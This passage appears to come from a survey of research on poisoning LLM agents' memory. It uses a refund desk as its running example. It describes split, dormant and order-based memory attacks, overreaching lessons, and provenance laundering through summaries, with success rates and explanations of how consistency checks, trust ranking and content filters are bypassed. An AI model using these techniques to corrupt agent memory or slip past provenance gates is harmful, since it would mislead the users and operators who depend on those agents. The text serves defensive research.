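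In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker increases the extra traffic slowly over several weeks. In the group's experiments, increases of 5% a week over three weeks gave a later attack a 50% chance of going unnoticed, compared with 4% against a detector trained on clean traffic.

Later work suggests that detection depends heavily on the speed of the change. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested three families of detectors on simulated machines whose readings gradually drifted. In every setting, the detection rate jumped from about 0% to about 100% once the drift passed a certain strength, which varied between detectors.

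Some detectors are harder to mislead. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal readings, were more robust to poisoning when they monitored industrial equipment. This may be because a pump or a valve can behave in only so many ways, a limit that doesn't apply to what customers can describe to a refund desk.

### Errors that copy themselves

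Agents that learn from their own work can get worse even without an adversary. Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. They also compared four rules for what to save, using GPT-4o-mini agents that started with the same memory.

| What the agent saves | Medical records (% correct) | Driving routes (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
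|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| What a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| What matches the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer. It worked best for all three agents, and saving every record worked worst. On the medical task, the agent with strict selection ended up with 1,012 records and was three times as accurate as the agent that kept all 2,411.

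The language-model reviewer nearly doubled accuracy on medical records, but on driving it did worse than saving nothing. A desk that plans to let a second model approve its precedents can't assume that any review is better than none.

To test whether stored mistakes were responsible, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's own routes in the retrieved examples with the correct ones. The agent did better at once. When it saved every record, or every record the language model approved, the gap between its performance with its own routes and with the correct ones kept growing. The researchers call this error propagation, in which the agent copies a mistake, saves the copy, and later copies that.

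Deleting records that had led to poor results helped when the reviewer was reliable. With strict review, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.33% to 67.67%. With the language-model reviewer, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, apparently because the reviewer misjudged results and deleted useful examples.

Planted content spreads in the same way. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tracked whether the bad records an agent retrieved were the originals or had appeared later. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content included a later copy. When the researchers tuned the planted text to each memory system, the range was 37% to 63%. The benchmark didn't let agents directly save retrieved text again, so the copies came from what the agents did and wrote afterwards, or from the memory system rewriting its own entries. Deleting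 only the original record would leave these copies in the store.

Many agents also save general lessons from experience, which gives errors another way to persist. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent derives a faulty rule, acts on it, and then derives it again from the results. For example, a few wrong approvals might lead a refund agent to note that lukewarm showers qualify for a refund. The agent would then approve more of these refunds, and if a supervisor deleted the note, it could write the note again from those approvals.

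Wang and colleagues propose keeping only what happened and how it turned out, and working out fresh guidance for each new task. Of the memory designs they tested, this one had the highest overall success on new tasks and needed the fewest calls to a language model. But it depends on the recorded outcomes being informative. If the desk never learns that a refund was a mistake, fresh guidance will lead it to repeat the mistake.

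### Evidence from deployed systems

Nearly all of these results come from experiments. Dash and colleagues write that "real-world incidents" illustrated the risk in Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but the original reports describe different kinds of events.

The Gemini case, which OWASP's slides also use, comes from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who planted false memories in his own tests. The Bedrock case comes from Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which built an attack in October 2025 to show that it was possible. Both demonstrations show that commercial products would store planted text and use it later, which a benchmark can't show, but they aren't evidence that anyone had used the method against real customers.

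The Azure reference leads to "Manipulating AI memory for profit", a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on companies trying to plant recommendations for themselves in the memories of people's AI assistants. The report is evidence of real attempts, but it doesn't establish how often they change what an assistant recommends. In MPBench, more items were stored than followed, which is a reason not to assume that such attempts usually work.

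Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a May 2026 report from the security company Socket about malicious code in 34 software packages. The attack was real, but it aimed to steal cryptocurrency, and a reviewer who found the code would have had good reason to reject it.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* briefly mentions recent incidents in which people misled Meta's customer support agents. These may be the closest cases to a refund desk. The paper cites them as evidence that false information can steer an agent, and treats storing such information in memory as a further step.

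None of these papers cites a confirmed case in which someone changed a deployed system's decisions through a series of individually harmless requests. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such an attack, unlike malware, leaves no code for an investigator to find. If someone gradually changed how a system decides refunds this way, the records would show only ordinary complaints and approvals.

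## Harm from combination, scope, selection and order

A supervisor could check every record in a case store, find each one true and correctly decided, and still have a store that leads to bad decisions. Two records can together suggest something that neither states. An agent can draw a rule from sound cases and apply it where it doesn't hold. The system may also learn from a small, unrepresentative set of its cases, or update its guidance in an order that gives the latest cases too much weight.

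### Fragments that mislead together

In the earlier boiler example, a record of a plumber's visit and a record of a cold shower in a different flat could lead a model to infer that the boiler had failed, though neither record showed it.

MemPoison, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in July 2026 (another paper from that year has the same name), compares split attacks of this kind with simpler ones. Its 1,227 cases have three levels:

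- **Single record (353 cases).** One record contains the whole falsehood, such as a wrong address for a company's software.
- **Split (253 cases).** Several records each hold a plausible piece of it.
- **Dormant (621 cases).** A record takes effect only in some natural situation.

The agent did each task once with only honest background in its memory and once with the adversary's records added. The corruption rate is the share of the second set of answers that matched what the adversary wanted. The table gives averages over ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all ten. Each model saw the top three records.

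| Defence | Accuracy with honest memory (%) | Corruption, single record (%) | Corruption, split (%) | Corruption, dormant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before storage | 93.7 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language-model judge before storage | 93.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Filter for unusual content | 94.0 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 94.0 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
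| Consistency check, filter and ranking together | 93.8 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check nearly eliminates single-record attacks but leaves more than two-fifths of the split ones. Gao and colleagues also gave each family of related cases equal weight, so that a few much-repeated scenarios couldn't dominate the results. The check still cut corruption from 51% to 4% for single records, but only from 52% to 23% for split ones.

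The way the check works explains much of the difference. It compares each new record with trusted ones already in memory and computes a risk score:

$$r=0.45\,a+0.35\,s+0.20\,u$$

Here $a$ measures how many words the two records share, $s$ whether they give conflicting web addresses, emails or similar details, and $u$ whether the new record uses words such as "update" or "replace". The check rejects any record that scores above 0.58. A message announcing a changed address can raise all three signals. If each signal runs from 0 to 1, a record with no conflicting details and no update words cannot score above 0.45, so it always passes. Nearly every fact sheet about a shower has neither, so the check would probably protect a refund desk less than the table suggests.

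The accuracy column also understates the drawbacks of the defences. The consistency check and the unusual-content filter admit the honest background records without testing them, so the column doesn't measure what happens to new honest records. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds aiming to keep 85% of honest records, which would mean losing about one in seven. They also tried rejecting every new record. Corruption fell to 3.7%, but agents then completed only 2.2% of the tasks that depended on a genuine update.

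### Why every fragment has to arrive

A split attack can get past the screen and still fail, because the agent sees only three records and the search may leave out a fragment. In 38.6% of split cases with write-time defences in place, memory held all the fragments but the search did not return them all. When every fragment reached the model, 86% of its answers were corrupted, compared with 37% for single records and 54% for dormant ones. A program scored the answers by matching words and sometimes counted an answer as corrupted when human reviewers called it ambiguous, so all these rates may be somewhat high.

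In the table, ranking less trusted sources lower barely affects single-record attacks but cuts split attacks by two-thirds. This is probably because pushing one fragment out of the top three can be enough to make a split attack fail.

The design of the search therefore also matters a great deal. Corruption from split attacks rose steeply as agents retrieved more records, starting at about two. In another test, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5 a Mem0 memory holding 500 records. Split attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time with embedding search alone and 40.7% with embedding and keyword search combined, perhaps because the fragments of one attack tend to share unusual words. A desk that combines both kinds of search, as is now standard, may therefore be more exposed than one that uses embeddings alone.

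### Removing records singly and in pairs

To find out which records produced an answer, one can take a record out of the retrieved set and run the same request again. Gao and colleagues did this with single records and with pairs. Let $s(M)$ be how closely the answer matches the adversary's goal when the model sees the records in $M$. The influence of record $i$, the influence of a pair, and their interaction are

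$$\Delta_i=s(M)-s(M\setminus\{i\}),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=s(M)-s(M\setminus\{i,j\}),\qquad \Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-\Delta_{ij}$$

Suppose two records at the refund desk lead to a wrong approval, and removing both lowers the score by 0.8. We can't tell from this drop alone how much of the effect comes from combining the records.

| How the two records produce the wrong approval | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_{12}$ | $\Omega_{12}$ |
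|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed, like the two boiler records | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Each contributes half | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only the first matters | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Either is enough, like two similar wrong approvals | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

In MemPoison's split cases, removing the fragments together lowered the score by 0.478 on average, and the interaction averaged 0.176. The main text treats a positive value as a sign that the harm comes from the interaction, while the appendix makes only the weaker claim that the two single removals overlap. If both fragments had been essential every time, the interaction would have been as large as the joint effect. The lower figure suggests that some "split" attacks depend mostly on one record. In the example of the company with two software environments, the attack probably depends mostly on the message giving the attacker's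 web address, since without it the model has no wrong address to repeat.

The last row of the table shows a limit of auditing by removal. When either of two records is enough to produce the outcome, removing only one changes nothing, so an auditor who tests them one at a time would clear both. With three near-identical precedents, even removing them in pairs would miss the problem.

For dormant records, the researchers compared a record's influence in its trigger situation with its influence in an ordinary one. Influence was 0.414 in the trigger situation, which was 0.242 higher than in ordinary situations, where it was therefore about 0.17. Because the records had some influence before the trigger, a test might catch some of them early.

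Removing the harmful records can also repair corrupted answers. When Gao and colleagues deleted the fragments of a split attack from memory and let the search retrieve other records in their place, 90.5% of the corrupted answers became correct. But they knew exactly which records to delete, and a desk would have to find them first.

### Rules that reach too far

During a storm, three guests lose power and report that they have no hot water. They cannot send photographs because their phones are dead. The supervisor confirms the power cut and rightly approves all three refunds. If an agent then summarizes these cases as "approve hot-water complaints without photographs", it will also skip a useful check when there is no storm.

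Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, set out to cause this kind of overreach. They fed an agent ten constructed cases through ordinary conversation, let it summarise them as a lesson, and gave it new tasks. In one travel case, an assistant books a flight to Miami without checking the weather, and a hurricane strands the traveller. In another, it books a cabin in Aspen and a blizzard follows. The agent concluded that it must check the forecast before any booking, and later wasted a step doing so for an indoor business meeting in Chicago. The medical version did more harm, because the agent learned to favour the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences and chose dengue fever for a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya.

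With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 38.6% on school mathematics and from 85.7% to 44.9% on medical exam questions. With GPT-5.4, a newer model, running in the agent OpenClaw, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6% on mathematics and from 93.1% to 69.4% on medicine.

The correctness of the cases contributed little to the attack, although the paper presents it as one built from correct, clean-looking cases. The next table gives the share of later tasks that went wrong (or, for tool use, took needless steps), by what the ten cases contained.

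| Content of each case | Mathematics (%) | Medicine (%) | Tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 8.9 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Problem and solution | 14.6 | 10.3 | 17.5 |
| Problem, solution and a disaster | 59.1 | 52.0 | 71.9 |

Most of the effect came from the disasters, which included multi-organ failure and death. A reviewer might well question a refund complaint that ended in either. The version a reviewer would find hardest to fault affected fewer than one task in five.

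The agent was prompted to act as a safety analyst reading incident records and to draw the most important principle from them, which also encouraged sweeping lessons. When the agent saw the same cases without summarising them, the attack's success rates dropped to 47.1%, 34.3% and 64.9%. The attack had little effect when only a few of the cases in a batch were the adversary's, and it was strongest when all of them were. A system that summarises a week of ordinary business would therefore be harder to mislead than one that draws a lesson from every small cluster of complaints.

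Wang and colleagues tried several defences. Their auditor model was told to look for, among other things, narrow rules stated as general principles, but it lowered the attack's success rate on mathematics only from 59.1% to 40.3%. Having the agent search for a wider range of cases before saving a rule lowered the rate to 37.4%. At the refund desk, the agent would look for hot-water complaints in which the supervisor did insist on a photograph. A debate between several agents lowered the rate to 28.9%.

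### The same test with genuine experiences

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested overreach without the disasters. Their agent reads a few past experiences, writes a policy of at most 120 words, and decides new requests from that policy without seeing the experiences again. The benchmark, published in October, interferes with this process at five points, which the paper calls interfaces:

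- **Content.** The adversary writes a bad policy straight into memory.
- **Evidence.** Forged experiences replace three of the four that the agent learns from.
- **Scope.** All the experiences are genuine, but they come from a misleading mix of situations.
- **Selection.** The agent learns from a different four of the same nine genuine experiences.
- **Path.** The agent learns from the same six genuine experiences in a different order.

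In one scope case, a support desk receives alerts about duplicate tickets. Merging two tickets is right when they share an account and an order number. The misleading history contains such merges, but also unverified ones that happened to turn out well. The agent writes the rule "When a duplicate ticket alert appears, merge the tickets." Under that rule, it would merge the tickets of two strangers who use the same display name.

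A request counts towards the results only if the model gives the right answer $y_r$ both with no memory and with memory formed from the unmanipulated history, $M_c$. The attack succeeds if the manipulated memory $M_p$ then produces the adversary's answer $y_p$. With $B(M,q)$ for the answer to request $q$ under memory $M$,

$$Q=\{q: y_r\neq y_p,\ B(\emptyset,q)=B(M_c,q)=y_r\},\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{|\{q\in Q: B(M_p,q)=y_p\}|}{|Q|}$$

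The refund experiments had only close calls. This rule selects requests that the model already handles correctly, so a successful attack means that memory made a correct decision wrong. Some of these requests may still be close calls, because the model answered only once in each condition, at a setting that minimises randomness.

| What the adversary changes | Success across six models, multiple choice (%) | Success across six models, written answers (%) |
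|---|---|---|
| Content | 20.4 to 90.6 | 48.2 to 95.8 |
| Evidence | 19.1 to 78.5 | 25.2 to 82.9 |
| Scope | 46.9 to 71.3 | 51.7 to 75.3 |
| Selection | 52.4 to 84.3 | 66.0 to 91.3 |
| Path | 37.1 to 95.1 | 43.2 to 91.1 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest multiple-choice figure in every row. It followed forged evidence 19.1% of the time, but followed a misleading mix of genuine experiences 46.9% of the time and a misleading selection 52.4% of the time. These figures can't be used to rank the dangers, because the rows differ in how the researchers built the cases and in which requests qualified. They show that a model can be fairly resistant to forgeries and still draw the wrong conclusion from true records.

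The eligibility rule also raises the percentages for written answers, where only about two-thirds of the requests qualified. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, counting every request in the denominator lowers the scope figure from 68.6% to 36.5% and the selection figure from 80.3% to 45.5%. The model got most of the excluded requests wrong even without a memory.

A desk that tests its guidance only on typical complaints would miss the damage from misleading scope. With the manipulated memory, DeepSeek correctly answered 99.4% of requests within the rule's proper conditions but 26.7% of those outside them. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 100% and 52.0%.

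### Keeping some cases and dropping others

Suppose the supervisor has decided nine complaints that arrived after the deadline. The supervisor approved four from guests who were in hospital or had no phone signal, and refused five from guests who forgot. If the desk keeps only four cases for writing its guidance and they happen to be the approvals, the agent may conclude that the deadline hardly matters. The bias here comes from which decisions the desk keeps, whereas a litigator chooses which cases the supervisor decides.

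Pan and colleagues tested whether the dropped cases would have prevented the mistake. On the requests that counted, DeepSeek answered correctly 28.8% of the time after learning from the misleading set of four cases and 96.2% after learning from all nine. Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 93.7%.

The extra information in nine cases compared with four can't be the whole explanation, because the eligibility rule admitted only requests that the model had already answered correctly after learning from a different four. The model needed a representative set. At a real desk, nobody knows in advance which four cases are representative, so keeping them all is safer.

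### When the latest case wins

An agent that revises its guidance after every case can reach different conclusions from the same cases. Suppose the desk's leniency towards lukewarm showers is a number $g$ that starts at 0, and each new decision $x_n$ (1 for an approval, 0 for a refusal) pulls it halfway:

$$g_n=\tfrac12\,g_{n-1}+\tfrac12\,x_n$$

Three refusals followed by three approvals give 0.875, while the reverse order gives about 0.11. A plain average of the six decisions is 0.5 in either order.

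In the benchmark's path cases, three successful experiences support one action and three support another. The designed order puts the three that support the wrong action last. DeepSeek gave the right answer 42.1% of the time with this order and 77.5% of the time with a random order. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 62.4% and 83.5%. Random order was not safe either, so a desk could still make a fair number of wrong decisions because of chance ordering.

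The last experience had the greatest effect. In a further test with DeepSeek, Pan and colleagues kept one experience in last place and shuffled the other five. The model chose the wrong action 65.8% of the time when the last experience supported that action, and 9.4% of the time when the last experience supported the right action. The order of the earlier experiences still mattered for many requests.

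The agent's instructions produce part of this effect. The agent must keep its current preference unless a new success conflicts with it, in which case it must revise the preference. It may not reconcile two successes by inventing a condition under which each would be right. An agent that follows these instructions will tend to favor the most recent success. Pan and colleagues compared this update rule with three others, on requests that qualified under all four.

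| How the agent forms its policy | Attack success, DeepSeek V4 Flash (%) | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Revises it after each case | 53.7 | 33.5 |
| Rewrites it after each case from all the cases so far | 52.3 | 14.2 |
| Gives newer cases more weight | 99.3 | 58.0 |
| Reads all the cases together at the end | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Reading the cases together almost removes the problem, at least when there are only six. The study did not test longer histories, which might be impractical to read all at once.

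A desk avoids this problem if it only stores each case and retrieves the most similar ones, without writing general guidance. Pan and colleagues stored the same cases in both orders in a memory of this kind, and the agent retrieved the same records and gave the same answer in all 209 tests. This kind of memory also has no step that discards cases, though the search still picks a few for each request. It does not protect against forgeries, which succeeded 50.2% of the time.

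### Five defences against misleading true records

Pan and colleagues also tested five defences. One filters out suspicious phrases, one deletes or rewrites suspicious sentences, and one has a language model judge each record. Task Shield checks whether the instructions in memory and the agent's answer serve the user's task. A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that different records lead to. Each cell gives the attack's success rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash, then Claude Sonnet 5.

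| Defence | Scope (%) | Selection (%) | Path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 / 46.9 | 68.9 / 52.4 | 56.8 / 37.1 |
| Keyword filter | 70.4 / 46.9 | 68.9 / 52.4 | 56.8 / 37.1 |
| Sentence clean-up | 70.4 / 46.9 | 68.9 / 52.4 | 55.2 / 36.1 |
| Language-model judge | 69.5 / 48.7 | 68.2 / 54.5 | 53.6 / 19.2 |
| Task Shield | 63.8 / 44.0 | 63.6 / 46.2 | 53.0 / 36.1 |
| A-MemGuard | 66.1 / 46.3 | 69.9 / 55.4 | 21.4 / 14.2 |

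No defence lowered the scope or selection figures by more than seven points. In the DeepSeek tests, where the researchers counted interventions, the keyword filter removed nothing.

A-MemGuard helped considerably with order, but in the scope tests with DeepSeek it quarantined records more often when the history was honest (46.5% of the time) than when it was manipulated (17.9%). An honest history contains cases that support different decisions because their circumstances differed, while a skewed history can be more consistent. With Sonnet 5, the defence also made the agent fail on 5.2% of the requests it had previously answered correctly from honest memory.

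These results may understate what the defences could do. Every defence that uses a language model ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and the researchers had to adapt Task Shield and A-MemGuard to fit the benchmark. None of the defences could check whether an event had happened, although such a check would help mainly against forgeries.

### What an outsider can control

Pan and colleagues chose the retained cases and their order themselves, so their figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often a customer could cause this. All their scenarios share one structure, in which an action is right under a narrow condition and wrong outside it. Several of the six models are the cheaper versions in their families. In the refund experiments, the largest models behaved differently from the small ones, so these percentages may not apply to the largest models.

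The researchers tested whether control over timing would be enough. They assumed a memory that keeps only the most recent successes, and an adversary who decides when each event finishes but cannot change the events or edit the memory directly. Controlling the timing reproduced the intended selection in all 144 cases. With an agent that updates after each event, it also reproduced the intended order in all 209 cases. But the adversary had a fixed set of events that had already succeeded, perfect control over their timing, and no competing traffic.

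Other guests' complaints make this much harder at a refund desk. Suppose the desk writes its guidance from the last four complaints, and an adversary who doesn't know when it will do so sends a tenth of all complaints. If complaints arrive at random, the chance that at least three of the four are the adversary's is about 0.4%. The chance that the latest one is theirs is 10%, so exploiting order would be easier than controlling the selection. If the adversary sends half of the complaints, as might happen with a rare kind of fault, the chance that they sent at least three of the four rises to 31%.

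An outsider needs less control over the desk's internal workings to exploit combination and scope than to exploit selection and order. They can get fragments retrieved together by describing them in words that a later request is likely to use. They can stretch a rule by bringing real complaints from unusual circumstances and leaving the agent to generalise. The desk can largely prevent harm from selection and order on its own by keeping every case and rereading them together whenever it rewrites its guidance. This would also put the photographs from ordinary weather next to the storm cases, provided that someone recorded the storm.

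## Checking where a record came from

A refund desk that keeps every case and rereads them together is still vulnerable to forged cases. The usual defence is provenance checking, which uses a stored item's recorded origin to decide how far to trust it and what an agent may do based on it.

Suppose the store holds a note that a host promised a guest a full refund over the phone. The desk can check whether the note is authentic, meaning it came from the account named on it and nobody has altered it since. It can also check whether the writer had the authority to create such a record, since only the host can make such a promise, though a guest may report one. Login records and digital signatures help with both checks, but they can't show whether the note is true, so someone has to ask the host.

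### Ranking records by their source

In August 2026, Karunanidhi measured how well source labels protect an assistant's memory from false statements. The system tested, Aegis, labels each record by the channel it came through. What the user types is "internal", while web pages and tool output are "untrusted". A record with either label may be accurate or wrong.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it, reusing the question's key words. These 360 false memories, all labelled untrusted, were about 1.2% of the records. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The system retrieved fifteen records per question, and three of them were false, always including the top-ranked one. The screen that checks content before storage had rejected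 none of the 360, so any protection had to come from the ranking.

Aegis ranks records by a weighted sum. Leaving out three further terms, the score of record $m$ for question $q$ is

$$\text{score}(m)=w_s\cdot\text{sim}(q,m)+w_t\cdot\tau(m)$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is embedding similarity, and $\tau$ is 0.7 for an internal record and 0 for an untrusted one. The default weights are $w_s=0.60$ and $w_t=0.15$. If a false record is more similar to the question than a true one by an amount $\Delta$, the true one still ranks higher only when

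$$0.60\,\Delta<0.15\times0.7,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\Delta<0.175$$

Copying the question's wording gained the false records 0.32. The default setting therefore made no detectable difference, and accuracy was 0.317.

Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin from 0.175 to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 0.475, but the new weights also allowed mediocre internal matches to outrank perfect untrusted ones. An internal record with a similarity of only 0.5 now scores 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.47, while an untrusted record that matches the question perfectly scores 0.45. Each question's history held about 250 records, so it usually had enough mediocre internal matches to fill the fifteen places.

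Two further tests changed which records carried the untrusted label.

| Records labelled untrusted | Accuracy, labels ignored | Accuracy, heavier trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False memories only | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| False memories and many honest records that answer nothing | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| The evidence that answers the question (no false memories) | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The middle row makes the defence look better than it is, because the honest untrusted records it excluded were only distractions. In the last row, the evidence did not reach the model for any of the 120 questions. The model mostly answered that it did not know, which is safer than a confident wrong answer but leaves the memory useless.

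The heavier weight also failed to keep out all the false memories. In the test where only false memories were untrusted, they still filled 8.8% of the retrieved places, presumably because they copied the question closely, which the honest evidence did not.

A refund desk is closest to the last row, since most of its information about a complaint such as a cold shower comes from guests. If it labelled their accounts untrusted and ranked them this way, it would lose the cases it most needs. Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion to the share of evidence in untrusted records, so a memory with a tenth of its evidence in such records would fail to answer about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer.

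Karunanidhi argues that no weight between the two tested settings would work either. A margin wide enough to offset a gain of 0.32 would also push each honest untrusted record below every internal record within 0.32 of it. This is an untested prediction from the formula, and it would fail in a store where few internal records come that close. Ranking less trusted sources lower did help against the split records in MemPoison.

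Karunanidhi's alternative is to cap the number of untrusted records that can be retrieved. If the system retrieves fifteen records and the cap is three, a fourth untrusted record could not be included, however cleverly it was phrased. Some honest untrusted records could also still be retrieved, whereas the heavier weight excluded them all.

Karunanidhi did not build this, and the main test suggests a difficulty with setting the cap. The false records in that test took exactly three of the fifteen places, so a cap of three would have excluded none of them. A cap of one would still have let one through, and any honest untrusted record would have had to compete with it for the only place. At a desk that retrieves three precedents, even a cap of one lets an adversary supply a third of the evidence.

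### How a record loses its origin

Source labels work only while they stay attached to the right content. Laundering means changing content so that its untrusted origin no longer shows. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to do it.

An agent's own summary can hide where a claim came from. For example, a guest writes that the host promised a refund over the phone, and when the conversation ends the agent saves the note "host agreed to full refund". The note leaves out that the claim came from the guest, so it looks like something the agent established itself.

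A trusted tool can have the same effect. If the guest types the claim into the booking comments, the company's own booking system will return it when the agent looks up the booking.

An adversary can also fake agreement, for instance by having several accounts report the same promise so that the agent treats the number of accounts as confirmation.

Summaries can easily disguise where a record came from. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had language models condense what an agent had read into memories, then counted how often outside content ended up looking like the user's own history or an established procedure. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use banking, travel and office tools, this happened in 95.8% to 100% of the malicious cases, depending on the model.

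With one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only 8.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action, although 99.0% of the memories had lost their origin. A test that counts only successful attacks would make that memory look fairly safe. The models had instructions to write helpful memories but none to track sources, so the figures describe systems whose designers haven't addressed the problem. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls the same failure "authority collapse" and tests for it in seven ways of condensing memories, each on seven language models.

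An agent can lose track of sources even without a memory feature. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) studies the summaries that coding agents write when a session grows too long for the model to read. A designer can add a check where a memory system decides what to keep, but a session summary has to cover everything, trusted or not, and merges it into one text.

Labels can also disappear by accident. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that an early version of a tool for merging an agent's guidelines rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including the number of past experiences that supported the guideline. A separate mistake counted a supporting record twice whenever the language model repeated the record's number, which made guidelines appear better supported than they were, even without an attacker. The developers now run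 a test to confirm that merging preserves the total support.

### Binding authority to origin

Louck proposes that the system record an item's origin when it arrives, based on the channel it came through and never on its text. Anything an agent or tool later derives from an untrusted item stays untrusted. So a note from a guest that says "host agreed to full refund" would keep the guest's level of authority, however official it looks.

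Before the agent does something consequential, such as making a payment, a gate uses the label to check where the decisive value came from, such as the account receiving the money. If it came from untrusted memory, the payment needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval from the user that covers only that payment. The system also keeps a tamper-evident log of these decisions.

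Louck proved three results with a model checker, a program that checks every state a small model of the system can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. Under the safety rule, an untrusted item may cause a consequential action only with two independent trusted confirmations or a fresh approval.

- **Judging content is not enough.** A gate breaks the safety rule if it relies on an item's content, or on a link to its source that rewriting can erase. The adversary gets an item stored, the agent paraphrases it, and the gate lets it through.
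- **Recording origin on arrival is necessary.** Without it, the model can reach a state that breaks the rule.
- **Recording origin and requiring confirmation is sufficient.** The rule held in all 3,270 reachable states.

A further machine check, combined with an argument by hand, extends the last result to any number of memory items and sessions.

The proofs assume that the system labels every channel correctly and that the trusted sources are independent. An adversary who takes over the booking system can produce false records with a trusted label, so the design requires two sources.

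Louck also compared this design with other defences on eight models. One defence scores how trustworthy an item's content looks. Another, called lineage tracking, follows links from each item back to its sources and treats the item as trusted if the links are missing.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded (%) | Laundered attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 |
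| Lineage tracking | 0 | 47 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 |

A stricter form of lineage tracking, which treats items with missing links as untrusted, stopped attacks that used summaries to hide where a record came from. It still let through 74% of the attacks that used a trusted tool, and it blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the kind of action the gate is designed to block, so the zeros in the last row are less impressive than they look. The more useful finding is that the gate still allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmation. In a related test, Louck removed the route for confirming outside information, and the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

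The design protects actions much better than it protects judgement. Louck reports that untrusted memories still biased the agent's answers under every defence, including this one. At a refund desk, for example, the guest's account details come from the booking, so the payment passes the gate. But the manipulated precedents had already influenced the model's decision that a lukewarm shower deserved a refund.

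A desk could require two trusted confirmations for each approval. But for most complaints about a shower, the only other witness is the host, so nearly every refund would go to a supervisor. The design also has a gap when a model infers a value from several untrusted fragments, as it might from the plumber's visit and the cold shower next door.

### No more authority than the weakest source

Xu and colleagues propose a related rule, which they call non-amplification. A summary may keep information, but it must not raise the authority of the information's source. For a claim $q$ in a memory $m$ that rests on the observations $o_i$,

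$$\text{auth}(q,m)\preceq\min_i\,\text{auth}(o_i)$$

The levels of authority run from "unknown" and "external" through "trusted tool" and "user history" to "user-confirmed" and "system". A claim can have a higher level than its weakest source only if the platform has recorded a confirmation for the same person, target and type of action. A payment needs user-confirmed support, while a lookup needs only an external source.

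The rule applies to each claim separately, which suits a case store because each precedent combines a guest's account with a supervisor's decision. The description of the shower has the guest's authority, and the decision has the supervisor's. If the agent merges ten precedents into a note that lukewarm showers qualify for refunds, the note depends on both the accounts and the decisions, so it gets only the guests' authority. The agent can't use the note to justify a payment until a supervisor confirms it. This would keep an agent from writing itself a lenient rule and then acting on it unchecked, though it would also delay sound rules.

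Xu and colleagues constructed 30 malicious and 12 legitimate cases and tested the rule on them, using memories written by Qwen2.5-14B. All the legitimate actions had a recorded confirmation.

| Defence | Unauthorised actions that went through (%) | Legitimate actions that went through (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 100 |
| Filter for suspicious content | 20.0 | 50 |
| Gate without preserved origins | 0 | 0 |
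| Gate with preserved origins | 0 | 100 |

A gate is useless if the summary has lost the records' origins, because it has to refuse everyone. Writing the origin into the text of the memory also did not work on its own. With Qwen2.5-3B and no gate, 96.7% of the attacks succeeded even though the memories contained readable notes about their sources. The origin has to be in a separate field that the model can't edit, and something other than the model has to check it.

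As in Louck's design, the protection depends on correct labels. 8.8% of attacks got through when the researchers forged a tenth of the confirmations, and 11.2% got through when they marked a tenth of the actions as less risky than they were. Missing labels did less harm, because the gate treats them as untrusted. With a fifth of the origins missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through.

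They leave out attacks that get a real person to give a genuine confirmation. If a supervisor approved whatever the software proposed, every proposal would have a genuine confirmation, and the rule would treat the software's mistakes as the supervisor's decisions.

### Trusting only vetted records

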